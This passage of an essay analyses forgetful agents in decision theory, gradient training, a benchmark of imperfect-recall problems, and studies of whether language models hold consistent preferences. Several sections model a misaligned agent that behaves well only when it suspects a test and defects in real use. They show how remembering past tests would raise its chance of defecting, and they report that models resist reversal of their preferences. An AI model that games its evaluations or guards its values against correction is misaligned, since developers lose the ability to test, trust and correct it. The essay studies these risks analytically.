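With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, the driver's average reward is 1 − p + 2p², and its slope is 4p − 1. If training starts at p = 0.3, the slope is 0.2, and p rises to 1, where he gets 2. If it starts at p = 0.2, the slope is −0.2, and p falls to 0, where he gets 1. He is then stuck, because he never passes the first exit and so never learns that continuing twice gives 2.

If every starting value of p is equally likely, a quarter of training runs end at the worse plan. Trying several starting points solves the problem in a case this small. With five, the chance that all of them end at the worse plan is 1 in 1,024.

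Gradient methods can also stall at a plan when slightly different plans would do better. The agent in the earlier example gets 5 if it goes left, then right, and then chooses x. If it always stops instead, it gets nothing. Moving a small probability ε from stopping to an even mixture of left and right would raise its expected value to 5 × (ε/2)², or 0.0125 for ε = 0.1. But the gradient is zero at ε = 0, so an exact gradient method doesn't move. Random noise in training would probably be enough to move it off this plan.

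In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues proved that these stopping points, known as Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points, are exactly the CDT equilibria. Each is a plan at which the slope is not uphill in any direction the agent can move. So training can lead a system that has no information about decision theory to a plan that a thirder who follows CDT would have no reason to change.

Finding the best plan is much harder. The problem is NP-hard, as mentioned earlier, because almost any hard optimization problem can take the form of a decision problem for a forgetful agent. Suppose we want to maximize 2x²y − 3xyz, where each variable is between 0 and 1. We can treat each variable as the probability of saying yes at one information set:

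1. A fair coin selects one of the two terms, and the agent doesn't see which.
2. For 2x²y, the agent faces decision x twice and decision y once. It gets 4 if it says yes every time.
3. For −3xyz, it faces x, y and z once each. It loses 6 if it says yes every time.
4. In all other cases it gets 0.

Its expected utility is ½ × 4x²y − ½ × 6xyz, the expression we started with. It is easy to see here that the best plan is to say yes at x and y and no at z, which gives an expected utility of 2. But the same construction works for polynomials with hundreds of variables, and nobody knows an efficient way to maximize all of those.

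Approximating the best plan's value is still hard, because it is NP-hard to tell whether some plan reaches a given value or every plan falls short of it by a fixed margin. By contrast, *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that an efficient algorithm can find a plan that comes close to passing the CDT test, but choosing the best of the plans that pass is NP-hard.

### Sixty-one test problems

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so typical cases might be easier. In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published a benchmark of 61 problems of three types to test this.

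In simulation problems, a developer tests an agent before deploying it, and the agent can't tell tests from real use. In one small example, a misaligned agent gets 10 if it behaves badly in real use and 1 if it behaves well. If it behaves badly in a test, it gets nothing and never goes into use. The developer runs a test with probability 4/5, and may run a second. Suppose the second test also has a probability of 4/5. If the agent behaves well with probability q, its expected utility is

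(10 − 9q) × (0.2 + 0.16q + 0.64q²).

Always behaving badly is worth 2 and always behaving well is worth 1. The best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43. When the agent behaves well less than about 2% of the time, doing so slightly more often lowers the plan's value, so training that starts in this range ends with an agent that always behaves badly. Training that starts anywhere else leads to the best plan.

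The second type is a search for suitable people or projects under privacy rules. It resembles the game Battleship, except that the player remembers only the hits and may fire at the same empty square again. The third type consists of randomly generated decision trees.

Tewolde and colleagues first tried Gurobi, a commercial program that is guaranteed to find a best plan if it finishes. With a limit of four hours for most problems, it finished only 17 of the 61. The largest problems had trees with millions of points, but Gurobi failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 points and on the other types with more than about 20,000.

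They compared it with methods that only look for a CDT equilibrium. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the agent's current mixture. It then chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. Unlike gradient descent, it has no step size to tune.

| Method | Finished | Found the best value of any method, including ties |
|---|---|---|
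| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad, a gradient method with adaptive steps | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching that resets negative totals to zero | 90.2% | 70.5% |

AMSGrad finished most often, but it had the advantage of using the best of 27 settings for each problem. Regret matching usually found plans at least as good, and the version that resets negative totals was typically much faster than plain gradient descent.

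On the problems selected for the paper's main results, the simpler methods matched Gurobi's value wherever Gurobi finished. But Gurobi ran out of time on a random tree with about 42,000 points. The best plan it had found was worth 0.69, compared with 0.65 for regret matching and 0.55 for gradient descent.

Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems on which all these methods do badly. In one, the value of a plan is 10 × (pᵏ − 0.1)², where p is the probability of taking the action. Always taking the action is worth 8.1 and never taking it is worth 0.1. If k is 22, the slope is negative for all p below about 0.9, so about nine in ten random starting points lead to the plan worth 0.1. An agent in this problem may face the same decision up to 44 times without knowing it.

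So training can leave a forgetful system with a poor plan even when its reward is exactly what its designers intended. We can't infer from the benchmark how often this happens to language models, because its programs adjust the probabilities at each information set separately, whereas a single weight in a neural network affects behavior in a vast number of situations.

### How consistent language models are

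Language models are first trained to predict text. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a simple example of how this could leave a model with different beliefs in different contexts. Suppose half of the training texts come from an author who affirms some claim and writes formally 80% of the time, and half from an author who denies it and writes casually 80% of the time. A perfect predictor then gives the claim a probability of 80% in formal conversations and 20% in casual ones. If a ticket pays $1 when the claim is true, a trader can sell it to the model for 80 cents in a formal conversation, buy it back for 20 cents in a casual one, and keep 60 cents.

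More data wouldn't help, because both numbers are correct predictions of the text. The trainers would have to reward agreement between contexts. Dragonevskiy tried this on small models by training them against a simulated trader. The trader's profit from bets on a claim and its negation fell by a factor of about a hundred, but half the runs ended with uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy also rewarded calibration. (A model that gives everything a probability of 50% never contradicts itself about negations.)

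Several groups have tested models' preferences directly. In the best-known study, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models, including GPT-4o, to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The models gave each answer in a separate run, so they couldn't make their answers consistent by remembering earlier ones.

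Larger models were more consistent. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices did so in below 1% of them. Larger models' ratings of lotteries were also closer to the average utility of the possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. But in open-ended questions, the largest models picked the option with the highest estimated utility only a little over 60% of the time.

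Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow. Their critics Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether those values persist when the task changes in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They gave similar choices to Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models answered either with no context or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

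The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts (the average correlation was 0.96), but about 61% of the outcomes moved significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89.

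If these rates governed real trades, somebody could buy from one copy and sell to another, as the bookie did with the married couple. But a model that writes a Reddit post may be predicting the arguments such a post would contain, without any change in its own priorities. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether its priorities change.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) used a stricter test of transitivity. It tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without step-by-step reasoning. For every pair of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and physical care, each model picked which violation was worse. Across the five models, six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, there were 60 sets of 21 comparisons.

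Only 36 of the 60 sets fit a single ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 out of 12. The overall result differs less from a cycle rate below 1% than it seems to, because seven principles form 35 groups of three. If each group independently had a 1% chance of a cycle, about 30% of the sets would contain at least one. A model that chose at random would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 sets.

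The order of the options is a bigger problem. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing it changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. In one case, Grok 4.1 Fast went from ranking physical harm as the worst violation to ranking it as the second least bad. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and levels of severity, four of the five models each fit a single ranking, and these four rankings were very similar. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match any ranking from an individual set. Mazeika and colleagues also average over the order of the options, so their utility functions may describe a model's average choices better than those of any single copy.

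*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) is more favorable to the idea that models have utilities. It points out that when a model answers with a single token, its choice probabilities have exactly the form of a standard economic model of choice with random utilities. In simple portfolio choices, the models therefore behave "like textbook rational agents". But this form comes from how language models turn internal scores into probabilities, and it doesn't guarantee that an option gets the same score in another prompt. The paper leaves open whether the preferences persist through longer reasoning or outside portfolio choice.

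Together, these studies suggest that training has given models stable broad priorities, which their copies share without communicating. There is much less evidence that every copy applies a single set of exact trade-offs, which an expected utility maximizer would need.

### What a system would pay to change

A system that can rewrite itself can change without waiting for training. For many forgetful agents, the most valuable change would be a better memory. If the absent-minded driver could count exits, he would get home every time and receive 4 instead of an expected 4/3, so at the bar a counter would be worth up to 8/3 to him.

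The misaligned agent in the simulation problem would benefit even more. If it could count tests, it would behave well until it had passed two and knew it was in real use. Its expected utility would rise from 2.43 to 6.76, and the chance that it behaves badly in real use would rise from about 22% to 64%. Its developer therefore has a strong reason to prevent it from gaining this ability.

If an agent acquires a reliable memory, the usual money-pump arguments apply to it again. Self-modification could therefore support the prediction about AI indirectly, by turning forgetful agents into the kind those arguments describe. How far this happens depends on the resources memory requires and whether anyone forbids it. For copies, the equivalent of memory is communication, which may be too slow if several have to act at the same moment.

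The value of commitment depends on when the agent decides. At the bar, the driver wants to keep his program fixed. But if he can rewrite it at an exit, and recalculates his expected payoff from the rest of the drive there, he switches to continuing with probability 1/3, and his average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1. Being able to modify himself makes him worse off, even though he does so only when it seems to raise his expected utility.

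Timing also matters for copies. Before the split, the original would pay up to $4 to make both copies give. A binding rule would be enough for this one choice. But if the original expects its copies to face many choices that it can't foresee, it would do better to make them care about their total payoff, because that covers every case. After the split, a selfish copy that follows CDT has no reason to make itself care about the total, because doing so would cost it $3.

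Mazeika and colleagues had current models rate futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. In larger models, the ratings fell more sharply as the strength of the original preference increased. This fits Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will protect their utility functions, although the study measured models' stated preferences, not their behavior.

Copies of a model may also give different answers depending on what they are doing. In the study by Trhlik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other three contexts.

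An original with a utility function can pass it on to its copies, but one with gaps in its preferences has no complete ranking to pass on. An original that can't rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album can still protect an account its copies share by giving them all the same fixed ranking. But it could put either item first, so knowing what the original wanted wouldn't tell us which item its copies will choose.
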